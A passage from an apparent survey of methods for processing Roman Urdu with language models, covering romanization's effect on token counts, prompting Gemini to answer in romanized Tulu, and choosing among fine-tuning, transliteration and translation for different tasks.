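The remaining approach is to convert native-script text to Latin letters. In *RomanSetu*, Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B with Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Malayalam. They collected about 500 million words in each language and in English, and used a transliteration model to make a romanized copy of the Indian text. They continued pretraining one copy of Llama 2 on the native scripts and another on the romanized text, then tuned each copy on 120,000 examples per language in the same script.

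Romanization greatly reduced the number of tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer needed 7.36 tokens per word for Hindi in Devanagari and 2.98 in Latin letters, so romanizing 500 million Hindi words cut them from about 3.7 billion tokens to 1.5 billion. Gujarati went from 18.44 tokens per word to 3.39. The romanized model matched or beat the native-script model across the tests, with the clearest gains in text generation. The researchers converted its output back into the native script for scoring, which added some transliteration errors and put the romanized model at a disadvantage.

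Romanizing Hindi with a model that imitates how people type gave 2.98 tokens per word, while a fixed, exactly reversible scheme gave 3.98. Llama 2 also translated the natural spelling better in early trials, but that spelling can't be converted back to the original script without guessing.

Newer tokenizers have removed most of the token savings from romanization. Arimbur and colleagues found that romanizing Urdu saves tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer but not with GPT-4o's. On the tokenizer that Raj and colleagues extended for Indian languages, romanized text takes from 1.59 times (Bengali) to 2.58 times (Tamil) as many tokens as native script. In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), which extends the same Nvidia model, Urdu made up a small share of the training text but received no new tokens.

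Deliberately romanizing Urdu still makes sense for a developer who has to use an older tokenizer, such as Qwen2.5's. But RomanSetu did not include Urdu, and starting with a model that has a better tokenizer avoids both the conversion and its errors.

Romanization can also help keep a model from answering in a neighbouring language. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (Devadiga and Chopra, 2026) studied a south Indian language with over 2 million speakers and very little online text. Tulu speakers often write it in the script of Kannada, a much larger language, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 88% of such prompts entirely in Kannada. With a long prompt and a romanization designed for Tulu, the share of responses containing Kannada words from a list fell to 5%, and tokens per word fell from 3.2 to 1.4.

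Most of that improvement came from the rest of the prompt. A plain instruction to answer in romanized Tulu produced Kannada words in 80% of responses. Adding grammar rules lowered this to 28%, then adding a list of 50 forbidden Kannada words lowered it to 12%, and adding an instruction to check the answer lowered it to 5%. The full prompt takes about 2,800 tokens, so the shorter spelling saves tokens overall only in conversations longer than about 1,600 words.

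Romanization would make Urdu harder to tell apart from Hindi, since the two look much more alike in Latin letters. Listing forbidden words in the prompt is more promising. For example, a prompt could tell a model to write *shukriya* for "thank you" instead of the Hindi *dhanyavaad*. Nobody has tested this for Roman Urdu.

### Choosing a route for each task

For classification with thousands of labelled comments, the evidence favours fine-tuning directly on Roman Urdu. Zubair's results are the best available for the language, and the fine-tuned model can take Roman Urdu text without conversion. A developer with few labels should first try a strong model, also without conversion. In Maab and colleagues' test, GPT-4 did well on Roman Urdu tweets without being trained on them. If that model does not do well enough, transliterating the text first is worth trying because it helped with the Indian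 health messages.

No published study compares the routes for question answering in Urdu. Judging by the U-MIRAGE scores, even a perfect translation from Roman Urdu would have added only about six points to GPT-5-Nano's score and about eleven to Llama 3.2 1B's. With the direct prompt, transliteration into Urdu script would not have raised either model's score. Translation therefore looks most useful for technical questions put to small models, and least useful for questions about Urdu poetry or wordplay, where the wording is part of the question. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* suggests that translators also struggle with Roman Urdu, so a real translator would achieve only part of the possible gain.

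For writing Roman Urdu, fine-tuning on romanized responses has the most evidence, but all of it is from Nepali. A translation step would produce an English answer that still has to be turned into natural Roman Urdu, and a transliteration step would keep any stiffness in the Urdu-script reply and add spelling errors. Fine-tuning suits a developer who needs a small model for cheap hardware. Someone who can use a leading commercial model may not need any of these methods, because native speakers rated GPT-5.5's romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada highly in Sharma and colleagues' test.

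A direct test for Urdu could reuse the Nepali recipe with 9,000 examples and a 3-billion-parameter model. It would compare the tuned model with an untuned one whose Urdu-script replies are automatically converted to Roman Urdu, using several hundred real questions that people typed in Roman Urdu. Native speakers should rate correctness and naturalness separately, without knowing which system wrote each reply.
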